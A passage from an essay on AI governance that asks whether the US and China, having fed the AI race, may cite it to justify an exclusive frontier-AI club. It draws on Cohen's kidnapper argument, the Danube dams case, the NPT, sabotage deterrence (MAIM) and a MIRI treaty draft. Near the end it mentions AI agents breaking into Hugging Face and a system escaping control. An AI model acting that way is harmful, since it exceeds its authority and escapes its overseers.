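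The controls also seem to have hurt Chinese companies. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy organization, cited the head of DeepSeek in a debate on whether the controls work. He had said that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. Critics reply that Chinese companies coped. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese AI companies were still obtaining banned chips and had trained excellent models on permitted ones.

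DeepSeek's success doesn't show that the controls failed, though people often cite it as proof. The company trained its R1 model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls and that Washington did not restrict until October 2023. Even if Chinese models are close behind American ones, they are probably further behind than they would have been without the controls, though nobody has measured by how much.

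The United States loosened its chip export controls in 2025, which offers a rough test of the two readings. If fear of American controls was driving China, looser controls should have eased its push for self-sufficiency. If China was waiting to exploit American weakness, it should have bought every chip it could. China did neither. In August 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that China's government had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, and said it expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency. China later ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips.

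This counts somewhat against the deterrence reading, although a patient rival might also prefer to make its own chips. A defender of the spiral reading could say that the controls were loosened too late, because a buyer that has been cut off once will expect to be cut off again. The new restrictions of November 2026 confirmed that expectation. Self-reliance therefore looks like an old Chinese policy that the controls made more urgent.

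Whether the controls made the race more dangerous is a separate question. Slowing a rival can make the leader safer, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a bigger lead always does. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment. But someone has to decide to use the lead that way, and the Trump administration has instead treated safety rules as an obstacle to keeping it. The controls may therefore have given the US government time for safety that it did not use.

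This domestic policy is the strongest evidence for the claim that governments sped up the race. The 2025 action plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure and faster government purchases of AI, especially by the military. The effect of the chip controls is harder to judge, because they slowed China's access to computing power while giving it more reason to catch up.

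### Would there have been a race anyway?

If both governments had stayed out of AI, American companies would probably still have raced each other. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. Researchers alarmed by the company's pace then left to found Anthropic, which became one of its closest competitors. This happened before the chip controls, and ChatGPT succeeded because people wanted to use it. Investors were offering enormous sums to whichever company looked likely to win, which gave companies a reason to hurry without government orders.

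Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The distinction is useful because governments clearly have more responsibility for their own rivalry than for the one between companies, but each race intensifies the other. A company competing with other American companies can tell the government that its real opponent is China, and a government worried about China has a reason to let the company go faster.

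Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke make roughly this argument in The Wire China. They say that US companies are racing each other to AGI while citing China as the justification. If they are right, the American government accepted a poor reason for leaving the companies' race alone, though it did not start that race.

It is even harder to say who started the rivalry between the two states. An American can point to China's 2017 plan, and a Chinese official can point to the American lead that the plan was meant to close. Either can also cite earlier trade disputes or military tensions that had nothing to do with AI. Neither the 2017 plan nor the 2022 controls required anyone to give up caution, although each made AI more important to the other government. So far, the evidence that the leading states started the race is weak.

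### Restraint that governments passed up

Governments can be responsible for a race they did not start if they could have restrained it and chose not to. The US government had the best opportunity, since most frontier companies are American and have to obey American law. It could have required all of them to spend longer on safety tests, and none would have lost ground to an American competitor by complying.

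If the United States had slowed down alone, China's companies would have caught up somewhat, which limits how much it could have slowed. DeepSeek needed only four months to match OpenAI's o1, so American companies might have lost their lead in models if they had all halted for a year. But the safety reporting that Trump stopped requiring in January 2025 would hardly have delayed any company by months. The government could have kept at least modest rules, but it chose to have fewer.

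The American and Chinese governments could also have cooperated more. They held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not follow them with a regular dialogue. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Chinese institutions were not part of the international network of government AI safety institutes. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on its trade blacklist. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that some American experts say the export controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance.

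China also made some offers. In February 2025 its leading AI experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes and proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see strong Chinese interest in such cooperation. They may be right, but the proposal committed China to little, and the government was becoming more secretive about its computing power in the same years. An offer to open a few large data centres to inspection would have been much better evidence of that interest.

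The failure to act was most obvious in Washington in the spring of 2026. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Liu. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within months, he was preparing for the US-China dialogue on AI. Such talks required no new invention, so the two governments could have started them years earlier.

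## May a state that helped start the race cite it to justify exclusion?

The evidence that the leading states started the AI race is weak, but they could have done more to restrain it, and American policy has probably sped it up. An advocate of the club could accept all this and still say that a race is the realistic alternative. The strength of that answer depends on whether people can justify a demand by citing a fact they themselves bring about.

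### The kidnapper's argument

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, describes a case in which they cannot. A kidnapper holds a child for ransom, and someone reasons as follows:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper will keep this child until its parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay.

A friend could give the parents this argument in good faith. Paying ransoms may encourage more kidnappings, but it is often the right thing to do when so much is at stake. If the kidnapper gives the same argument, changing only the pronouns, the premises are just as true and the conclusion still follows. But he cannot use it to justify his demand, because the second premise is true only because he makes it true. The parents can ask him, unlike the friend, why he is keeping their child, and he has no decent answer.

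Cohen's real target was a 1988 tax cut, in which the British chancellor, Nigel Lawson, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders said that inequality is acceptable when it makes the worst-off better off, and that talented people would work less at 60%, which would leave the poor worse off. Cohen accepts the principle and doesn't dispute the prediction. He imagines a rich person putting the argument to a poor one, who asks why the rich would work less at the higher rate when they would still be much better off than the poor. The rich could say that they deserve the money or have a right to it, but the argument for the cut was meant to work without such claims.

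Cohen calls this the interpersonal test. If an argument for a policy relies on a prediction about how some people will behave, those people should be able to make the argument to anyone else in the society and justify that behaviour. If they can't, others may still have reason to adopt the policy, but it lacks what he calls a comprehensive justification.

### "Otherwise we shall race"

Advocates usually state the race argument in the third person, as a forecast of what would happen without a regime. If a leading state puts it directly to an excluded state, it becomes:

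1. States should do what lowers the risk of catastrophe.
2. Unless you accept exclusion, we shall race, and the risk will be higher.
3. So you should accept exclusion.

The excluded state can now ask, "Why would you race?" A leading state that believed the first premise would already have a strong reason not to race. Cohen finds the same tension in the tax argument, since the more the rich care about the poor, the less willing they should be to make the poor worse off by working less. A leading state could make its argument consistent by replacing the first premise with "each state should do what is best for itself", but the argument would then only be advice about the excluded state's interests, which is advice a kidnapper can also give.

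An adviser to the Brazilian government could say that the United States and China will race unless Brazil accepts the club, and that Brazil should therefore accept. Nobody can ask the adviser to justify the race, because the adviser is not part of it. Brazil's president could say the same to its congress. An American scientist who opposes racing could also make this argument, because Cohen lets members of a group use such an argument if they do not share the intention it attributes to the group.

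Cohen also imagines a poor person telling the rich that they will work less if taxes rise, and so should vote against the increase. Some of the rich might protest that they would at least like to try to keep working. An American or Chinese official should feel similar discomfort if an excluded state asked to be shut out because the two powers were otherwise bound to race.

A government can avoid this discomfort by talking about its own plans as if they were facts about the world. An outside analyst who says that AI has "no pause button" is making a prediction, but a government that says so is partly announcing a decision, because it could pause its own companies. Cohen compares people who talk this way to a kidnapper who apologizes and then states, as a fact, that he won't release the child without payment.

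The comparison with a kidnapper is unfair to the leading states in one way, because he takes the child to get paid, while they are not racing to make other states accept exclusion. This difference doesn't make the argument sound. Cohen considers a kidnapper who likes children and would prefer to keep the child if nobody paid. On a distinction that many philosophers draw, this kidnapper is warning the parents rather than threatening them, because he would keep the child even if doing so gave him no leverage, but he still can't justify keeping the child.

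A second difference helps the leading states more. The race in the original argument is among many states, so the excluded states might cause some of the danger. If smaller states would start races with their neighbours, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect, a leading state may cite those races, because it does not make that part of the premise true. The excluded states would then have to explain why they would race.

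In Cohen's example, Soviet generals might have told Lithuania's independence leaders to give up because the army would otherwise intervene and cause widespread bloodshed. The leaders could have told the generals not to intervene because the Lithuanians would persist anyway and there would be bloodshed. The two arguments have the same form, so their form cannot show who is right. Each side has to defend what it plans to do. This also applies to an excluded state that wants frontier AI so as not to depend on a foreign power, though it may have a better defence than a leading state that wants to stay ahead.

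A diplomat might object that states don't owe one another justifications, and Cohen accepts that his test matters only between parties who do. When Harold Wilson was prime minister, his government defended some of its economic policies by citing what bankers in Zurich would otherwise do. Nobody expected the government to ask the bankers for a justification, because they were foreigners whose behaviour Britain had to allow for. Excluded states could treat Washington and Beijing in the same way. But an advocate of the race argument who adopts the diplomat's view has to give up the argument's last step, that the regime is justified to the excluded states.

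### Necessity and the Danube dams

International law also limits when a state can rely on an emergency it helped to create. A state that breaks an international obligation can sometimes escape responsibility by pleading necessity. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, written by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, sets strict conditions for this plea. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed. Even if the act meets these conditions, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency.

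The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this rule in its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had signed a treaty in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned the dam there in October. It pleaded "ecological necessity", partly because it feared for the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

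The Court agreed that Hungary had an essential interest in its natural environment but rejected the plea. The dangers were too uncertain to count as an established and imminent peril, and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. For example, it could have protected the riverbed by regularly adding gravel, or supplied Budapest with treated river water at a higher cost.

The Court added that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary presumably knew what earlier studies had found when it signed the treaty. It asked for slower construction in 1983 and faster construction in early 1989, then suspended the work three months later.

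A leading state that pleaded necessity for excluding others from AI would have trouble with several parts of this judgment. The Court held that fear of a possible peril is not enough, although a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. Few people would say that an AI catastrophe is certain. Looser coordination might be another way to meet the danger, and under the Court's reasoning a higher cost would not rule it out. The leading state also could not be the sole judge of whether it met the conditions.

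However, the legal parallel is only partial. Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation, but a government that refuses to sell chips may not have broken one, and a treaty that states freely join needs no excuse. A club that committed aggression by attacking data centres in excluded states could not plead necessity, because the plea never covers breaches of international law's most basic prohibitions.

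The 1997 case also doesn't settle the hardest question about AI, which is what should happen when the peril is real and imminent, only one remedy exists, and the state using it helped cause the peril. Hungary lost on other grounds before the Court considered its own contribution to the peril. Under the text of Article 25, such a state could not plead necessity. But it might still be right to act and accept legal responsibility for the harm, as someone might break a speed limit to reach a hospital and then pay the fine.

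It can also be hard to decide whether the conditions hold. After Argentina's economic crisis of 2001–2002, foreign investors brought claims over its emergency measures. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *State of Necessity* (2011) lists seven tribunals that rejected Argentina's necessity plea and two that accepted it. One disputed point was Argentina's own part in the crisis. The causes of an AI race would probably be at least as hard to agree on.

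The bar on contribution exists because a state that could escape its obligations by citing an emergency it had created would have less reason to prevent emergencies. That reason still applies to AI. Similarly, if excluded states had to ignore a leading state's refusal to negotiate, that state could strengthen its case for exclusion by refusing.

Cohen asks whether the speaker can justify what it is choosing to do, while the legal rule depends on what the state has already done. A government that helped start the race but would now gladly stop might pass Cohen's test and still be barred by a rule like Article 25. A government that had no part in starting the race would fail Cohen's test if it insisted on racing when it could safely hold back.

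### Replies on behalf of the leading states

One reply is that the danger is real whoever caused it. This is true, but the child in Cohen's kidnapping example is in real danger too. The reply shows that excluded states should take the race seriously, and Cohen never denied that the parents should take the kidnapping seriously.

This reply is much stronger if the leading states can no longer control the race. Suppose a man carelessly starts a fire that threatens a whole street, and he can no longer put it out just by choosing to. He may certainly tell his neighbours to leave. If he is the only one with a hose, he may even drag it across someone's garden without permission. But he should pay for any damage to the garden, and he can't keep feeding the fire in the meantime. To rely on this reply, the leading states have to show that they have stopped adding to the danger wherever they safely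 can.

*No single state can end the race.* Cohen leaves room for this reply, because people who cannot act otherwise do not choose to make a premise true. He doubts that talented people cannot work as hard at a 60% tax rate. A state's inability might be more genuine, because holding back could be disastrous if its rival raced. But a state in a trust dilemma could stop if it had enough assurance that its rival would stop too.

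Cohen also accepts that people may refuse a burden that would leave them worse off than everyone else. An overworked surgeon whose life would be miserable without high pay can therefore justify that pay to the poor. A government can make a similar argument if holding back would put it under its rival's domination. It can't if it would lose only part of its lead, because it would still be richer and more secure than almost every excluded state.

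The reply is weaker when the leading states act together. In Cohen's example of a large band of kidnappers, each member can truthfully say that the child would remain captive even if he quit, but none of them can use that fact to justify the demand "pay us". If the United States and China jointly ask other states to accept a club, they cannot blame the race on each other, because together they could end their own part in it.

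The rival governments could answer that keeping others out is easier than restraining each other because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, exports are easier to monitor than domestic development. Two rivals might therefore be able to enforce export controls but not a joint pause. This is a fair defence of failing to agree on restraint that neither side can verify, but it doesn't excuse either government from imposing safety rules on its own companies when those rules would do little to weaken its position.

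A leading state might add that any other state in its position would race too. Cohen's poor person answers a similar claim by saying that neither side knows this, and that some rich people take less than they could get. Even if the claim were true, it would justify little. A slave owner might be right that his slaves would have kept slaves if born into his class, but this would not make slavery acceptable.

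A president who takes office during a race did not start it and should not be blamed for starting it. But states remain responsible for their commitments when governments change. Hungary stopped work on the dams during a political upheaval. The International Court of Justice acknowledged that the upheaval had made it hard to reconcile different views, but still counted Hungary's earlier choices against it.

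The reason for this goes beyond legal tidiness. A new government inherits any lead its predecessors gained by racing, along with the companies, chips and data centres, so it can hardly keep all of that and disown the harm done in getting it. The reply also does not cover what the new government does next. If it keeps racing, it makes the premise of the race argument true by its own choice.

*Refusing a useful regime punishes the innocent.* If a club would prevent a catastrophe, a government that rejected it out of resentment would endanger its own citizens and everyone else. But Cohen defends a right to be stubborn. He thinks poor people are not necessarily irrational to vote for higher taxes when they know the rich will respond by working less, because people can care about their self-respect and about not cooperating with something unfair. Similarly, workers sometimes stay on strike after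 it has stopped making financial sense.

The risk of catastrophe changes that calculation. Strikers mostly risk their own wages, whereas a government that wrecked a useful regime would risk the lives of people who had no say. This is the strongest of the four replies, but it is an argument against refusing the regime and doesn't give the leading states a right to exclude others. The parents may have to pay to save their child, but the kidnapper still has no claim to the money. An excluded state could also accept the regime for now while publicly disputing its terms, which would protect the innocent without conceding that the regime was fair.

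### Accepting, demanding and owing

The race comparison could support three conclusions: that an excluded state has a prudent reason to accept the club, that the leading states are entitled to demand that it accept, and that they owe it something in return.

An excluded state has a prudential reason to accept the club if a race would leave it worse off than the club would, whether the leading states started the race or tried hard to prevent it. Crooked Timber's *Justice for We But Not for Me* (2009), a blog post on Cohen's later work, notes that paying a kidnapper is often prudent, and perhaps even having a general policy of paying, but that nobody has to call the payment just.

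That reason would disappear if the threatened race would not happen. Cohen sets aside rich people who are bluffing when they say they will work less after a tax rise. A leading state that fears losing control of AI might not race even if every excluded state rejected the club. Before giving anything up, excluded states should check whether the leaders would really race, and should be wary of warnings from officials or companies that have exaggerated the race before. They also have to consider that if they give way to one such warning, they may soon hear another.

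A state's entitlement to cite the race depends on who caused it, and the earlier example can show how. An excluded state's prospects score 20 under a race, 40 under the club and 60 under looser coordination. The leading states usually compare the club with the race and claim a benefit of 20. But they shouldn't be able to count any part of the danger that they wrongly created, so they should compare the club with how things would have been without their wrongdoing. The figures in the table are invented, including the 30 for a milder race.

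| The leading states' part in the race | The excluded state's prospects without it | Benefit of the club that they may cite |
|---|---|---|
| They started it, and looser coordination would otherwise have come about | 60 | None, since the club is worth 20 less |
| They sped it up, and a milder race would have happened anyway | 30 | 10 |
| They failed to stop it but had no duty to | 20 | 20 |
| They failed to stop it although they could have and should have | 60 | None, since the club is worth 20 less |

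In the first row, the leading states have made the excluded state 40 points worse off and offer to restore half of that. The excluded state should probably take the offer, but the leaders can't present it as a favour. In the second row, the leaders can still make part of their argument. A benefit of 10 may not be enough, though, because Buchanan and Keohane ask for more than an improvement on having no institution.

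The last two rows depend on whether the leading states had a duty to stop the race. Every state fails to prevent most of the world's harms, and nobody would say that Brazil lost the right to cite the race by failing to restrain OpenAI. The United States has authority over most frontier companies, so its inaction is easier to criticize. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice restated states' general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. If a similar duty applies to dangerous AI, a government that let its companies race could have contributed to the race by failing to act. But the Court was discussing the environment, and it is uncertain how far the duty extends.

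However, a good record alone would not give a leading state this entitlement. If a state in the third row could safely stop racing but refuses to, it is making the premise true now, and it cannot cite its own refusal as a reason for others to accept exclusion.

What the leading states owe depends only partly on fault. Hungary acknowledged before the Court that even a valid plea of necessity would not remove its duty to compensate its partner. By the same reasoning, leading states that had done nothing to cause the race would still owe excluded states compensation for what those states gave up. This could be cheap access to the best models or help in building other parts of their economies. A state that started or sped up the race would also owe compensation for the danger it added, although nobody knows how to calculate the amount.

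A leading state also has a separate duty of restraint, which it can't meet with money. If it paid generously for exclusion but kept racing, everyone would still face the danger that the club was meant to reduce. The duty lasts as long as the state's own racing adds to that danger, even if it did not start the race, and is strongest where the state could slow down at little risk to itself.

Restraint might also let the leading states receive an exclusive right as an offer instead of demanding it. *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) answers Cohen by distinguishing unequal pay that someone demands from unequal pay that others offer, and argues that offers can fit an ideal of society as cooperation for mutual advantage. Excluded states might similarly offer a few states the sole right to develop frontier AI because they think fewer developers would be safer. But the offer would be real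 only if they could withhold it without setting off a race, so the leading states would have to restrain themselves first.

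## Would an exclusive club end the race?

Even if the leading states can fairly cite a race to justify excluding others, exclusion helps only if it reduces racing. Premise 3 of the race argument assumes that it would, but whether it does depends on the club's rules. An entry limit keeps outsiders from developing frontier AI. A member limit restricts what members may develop, or how fast. If a club has only entry limits, its members can race each other as hard as before.

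In the earlier example, an excluded state's prospects scored 20 under a race and 40 under the club. The club earns its extra 20 points by making catastrophe less likely, so it would lose most of them if its members went on racing each other. Many existing arrangements and proposals have no rule against that:

| Arrangement | Limit on outsiders | Limit on members' own development |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | They can't freely buy advanced chips | None |
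| US order of June 2026 | Foreign nationals lost access to two models | None |
| NPT+, in the account of Emery-Xu and colleagues | They promise not to acquire the technology | Norms of use, but no cap on development |
| Belfield's chip agreement | They get no advanced chips without a certificate | Safety regulation at home |
| Finke's treaty | Members press them to join | A cap on computing power for training |

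Governments have an obvious reason to prefer entry limits, which mostly burden other countries. Member limits also require a state to open its own programme to its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that international nuclear inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. Inspection is harder still where AI overlaps with cyber weapons. Inspectors can count warheads without making them less destructive, but a cyber weapon depends on secrecy, so a state that shows one to an inspector may no longer be able to use it.

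### The gap between first and second

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the two most capable teams matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has a capability of 0.9, China 0.8 and a third state 0.4, and that enmity is 1.

| Who competes | Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1 | 90% |
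| The United States and China | 0.1 | 90% |
| The United States and the third state | 0.5 | 50% |
| All three, after the third state has reached 0.85 | 0.05 | 95% |

In the model, barring the third state changes nothing while it is far behind, but removing China would cut the risk by almost half. This is a problem for a club that includes both leading states, because it admits the one competitor whose absence would have made the leader safer. But it is not a good argument for trying to force China out, because the model leaves out war.

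The case for the club is stronger if the teams know nothing about one another's capabilities, because the number of contenders then directly affects the risk. If dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible gap in capability (a µ of 1), and enmity is again 1, three contenders face a 67% chance of disaster and two face 50%. But the third contender in this calculation is as likely to win as the others, whereas American companies are unlikely to be shortening safety tests today for fear of a Brazilian rival.

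A club could even make its members race harder. If only two states may build frontier AI, the winner faces no third supplier, so coming first is worth more. On the other hand, a club might make restraint easier, because two governments can agree on limits and check compliance more easily than ten can, but the members would still have to negotiate those limits.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance, keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would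 sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centres.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates this argument as claims that readers can test separately, including that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, and that they would therefore use force to prevent it. The fear seems plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to an attack, because a government may fear war with a nuclear power even more.

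If MAIM works, the leading states stop short of the final bid for dominance because they expect it would provoke an attack. They keep competing below that threshold, and the competitiveness part of the strategy encourages them to. But nobody knows which training run would produce a decisive advantage, so a state could keep approaching the threshold while claiming to be far from it, and a nervous rival could attack a project that would never have crossed it.

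*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, because each side's threats slow the other. But it doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, even if it held back the most advanced systems for a while. It also warns of military escalation, because developers will try to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage. If they succeed, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

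*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a possible way to restrain the leading states. The restraint comes from their threats to sabotage each other, not from non-proliferation, the policy that excludes others. Keeping AI from terrorists may be an excellent idea, but even if that failed, the United States and China would have the same reason to fear sabotage.

### A lead large enough to spend

In "The Free World Must Prevail", from *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for winning the race rather than balancing it. He thinks a coalition of democracies led by the United States needs a "healthy lead", perhaps two years. That lead would let it pause for six months at a critical point, or shift a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. He expects the United States to race without restraint if its lead is only two months.

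He considers an early treaty on safety "fanciful" because governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break out of any agreement. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety rules.

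Under this plan, the United States and China race until China has lost and stops. The United States then slows down because it can do so without losing its lead. The plan fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues better than a club of two does, since in that model a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But only China's exclusion matters here, because barring Indonesia would add nothing to the American lead over China.

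The lead also has to exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up that entire lead. He could reply that the United States is much further ahead in chips, and that this will matter more once AI systems do most AI research. He also thought American companies' better algorithms might come to be worth as much as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger if China did not steal them, though at the time he thought stealing them would be trivially easy.

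Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as proof that his plan can work, because the United States led and then offered help with civilian nuclear energy in return for non-proliferation. The dates don't fit this very well. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, twice as long as the lead he asks for, but it did not turn that monopoly into a working agreement. The NPT came in 1968, after the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested weapons, and the United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union, which it had failed to keep from getting the bomb.

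A deeper problem with the offer to China is that, if Aschenbrenner is right, nobody could hold the United States to its promise of non-interference once it had won. He expects the winner to be able to destroy its opponents' nuclear forces without taking significant casualties. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, but they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever develops transformative AI. A Chinese government that shared this doubt would have good reason to race harder, or to attack, before the United States was safely ahead. Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would prevent last-ditch sabotage, but it would reassure China only if China believed it.

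So far, governments have not followed the plan. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It also notes that commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response he expected. The US government has since tightened the controls again.

### An agreement that binds both leaders

*An International Agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China stop together. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors check whether the chips in these facilities are running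 existing AI systems or training new ones.

The leaders would stop because each feared superintelligence and could verify that the other had stopped too. That assurance could be enough in a trust dilemma, but MIRI's researchers concede that the political will does not yet exist and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 falls far short of a verified halt.

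The draft is much less exclusive about who may build frontier AI than about who governs the agreement. Excluded states would face the same limits on training as the leaders, but the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, which could later admit others.

The US and China could instead agree to keep dangerous AI from everyone else while still competing with each other. This would be far easier to negotiate, because both would keep their programmes and neither would have to admit inspectors. But it would not change the gap between first and second place or the danger that comes from that gap.

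### When latecomers matter

A state that is far behind matters if it has time to catch up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it never has time, because the race ends when the leader finishes. A pause would give it time. According to the MIRI draft, a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier, although nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence. Neither leader is likely to stop for long if a third state can overtake both.

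This is the best argument for entry limits because it makes restraint at the frontier depend on them. But it supports exclusion only if the club's members hold back. If they keep racing, the leaders are already moving the frontier away from latecomers, so they have no need to exclude them.

Latecomers could also misuse a system without leading the race or even joining it. Situational Awareness gives the example of North Korea, which the US government believes has a biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. An AI that supplied the missing expertise would be dangerous in North Korea's hands even if much better systems existed elsewhere. An entry limit could reduce this danger whatever the leading states did. But it would have to apply to particular dangerous abilities, and the case for it would rest on the risk of misuse, which would exist even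 without a race.

Finally, a latecomer might build AI with less care. The model counts only the winner's precautions, but a less capable system could still escape control and do serious harm. A poor state might have fewer safety researchers, and a state in a hurry to catch up might skip tests. But developers in likely member states have had safety failures too, such as when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and there is little evidence that excluded states would be more careless.

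### What the nuclear treaty limited

The NPT shows that limits on entry and limits on members can have very different results. When it opened for signature in 1968, the United States had just under 30,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union a little over 9,000. In 1986, when the world's total peaked, the United States had about 23,000 and the Soviet Union about 40,000. Together, the two stockpiles grew from about 39,000 to about 63,000 over those 18 years. The American figures are official, while the Soviet ones are Western estimates.

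The NPT set no cap on these stockpiles, so it did not fail to enforce one. Article VI obliges the parties only to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The Soviet Union and the United States later agreed on reductions in separate treaties, including one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and one on strategic weapons in 1991.

The treaty's record on keeping new states from getting nuclear weapons is much better. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s. Five had tested them by 1968, and only nine have them today. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the treaty.

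The count doesn't prove that the treaty caused this. States with no interest in the bomb had the least reason not to sign, while India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want it, never joined. American security guarantees also reduced allies' need for their own weapons. Still, the treaty gave governments a common rule and inspectors who could look for violations, and American pressure would probably have been less effective without them.

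If an AI club worked as well as the NPT, it might keep the number of states with frontier AI very low while its members built ever more powerful systems. Their race could be worse than the nuclear arms race. Thousands of extra warheads did not necessarily make nuclear war more likely, because each side could already destroy the other. But a more capable AI may be harder to control than the one before it, so every step in the members' race could add to the danger.

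The difference also makes limits on members harder to keep. Situational Awareness points out that the arms control of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so a secret programme to build a few more would not have given either a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, even a brief violation would matter.

### How AI leaks out of a club

An entry limit works only as long as members can keep frontier capabilities to themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs of AI into algorithms, data and computing power, and note that the first two are easy to copy, share or steal. In the United States, regulating software may also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Most proposals for a club therefore rely on controlling chips.

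A developer needs fewer chips if it trains its model on answers from a rival's model, as Chinese companies did with Anthropic's models. This is a problem for NPT+, because the remote access that would compensate excluded states would also give them answers to train on. Members could check users' identities and look for suspicious patterns of use, but tighter checks would make the access less useful to those states.

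Better algorithms gradually weaken a limit on chips. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform very roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would need about three years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. If researchers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computation, the cluster would need less than four months. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. A club that controlled only chips would have to keep lowering its limits and would eventually restrict ordinary computing.

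Developers also publish some models for anyone to download. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the draft's limit. R1 came from China and gpt-oss-120B from the United States, the two most likely members of a club. A lasting entry limit would need at least one member limit, a rule on what members' companies may publish.

Theft could undo a lead completely. Aschenbrenner thinks a spy could pass on the essential recipe for a frontier model in an hour's phone call, and that a government that stole the finished model would not have to train its own. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Theft is a more serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan than for a club of two, because his plan needs China to stay well behind. But leaks between a club's two members would also keep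 them close together, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the leaders are close.

### What delay would buy

Advocates can accept that AI will spread beyond the club and still defend exclusion, because a few years' delay may be very valuable. Even if the NPT had only postponed a dozen nuclear programmes by 20 years, governments would have had that time to settle the disputes behind them.

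The value of a delay depends on whose progress it slows. Suppose the leading states would build a dangerously capable AI in 2030 and latecomers would do so in 2032. A club with only entry limits holds the latecomers back until 2036. Everyone gets four more years before a latecomer can misuse such a system, and members could use those years to repair vulnerable software or prepare for new biological threats. But the leaders still build theirs in 2030 after the same hurried race, so the club does not reduce the earlier danger from their systems.

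Now suppose that the leaders also agree to stop. Without an entry limit, a latecomer builds the first dangerous system in 2032. With one, the first dangerous system arrives in 2036. The same exclusion now gives safety researchers six more years than the race would have, whereas without the agreement to stop it gave them no extra time. In Gan's model, slower development is safer because of that extra time.

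These dates are invented, and real delays could be much shorter. Exclusion also gives other states a reason to build their own chips and hide their data centres. The MIRI draft warns that hardware may spread and supply chain bottlenecks may loosen if governments wait too long. The leading states need those bottlenecks both to keep others out and to check that each leading state has stopped. If they spend the coming years only on keeping others out, they may no longer be able to verify a halt when they want one.

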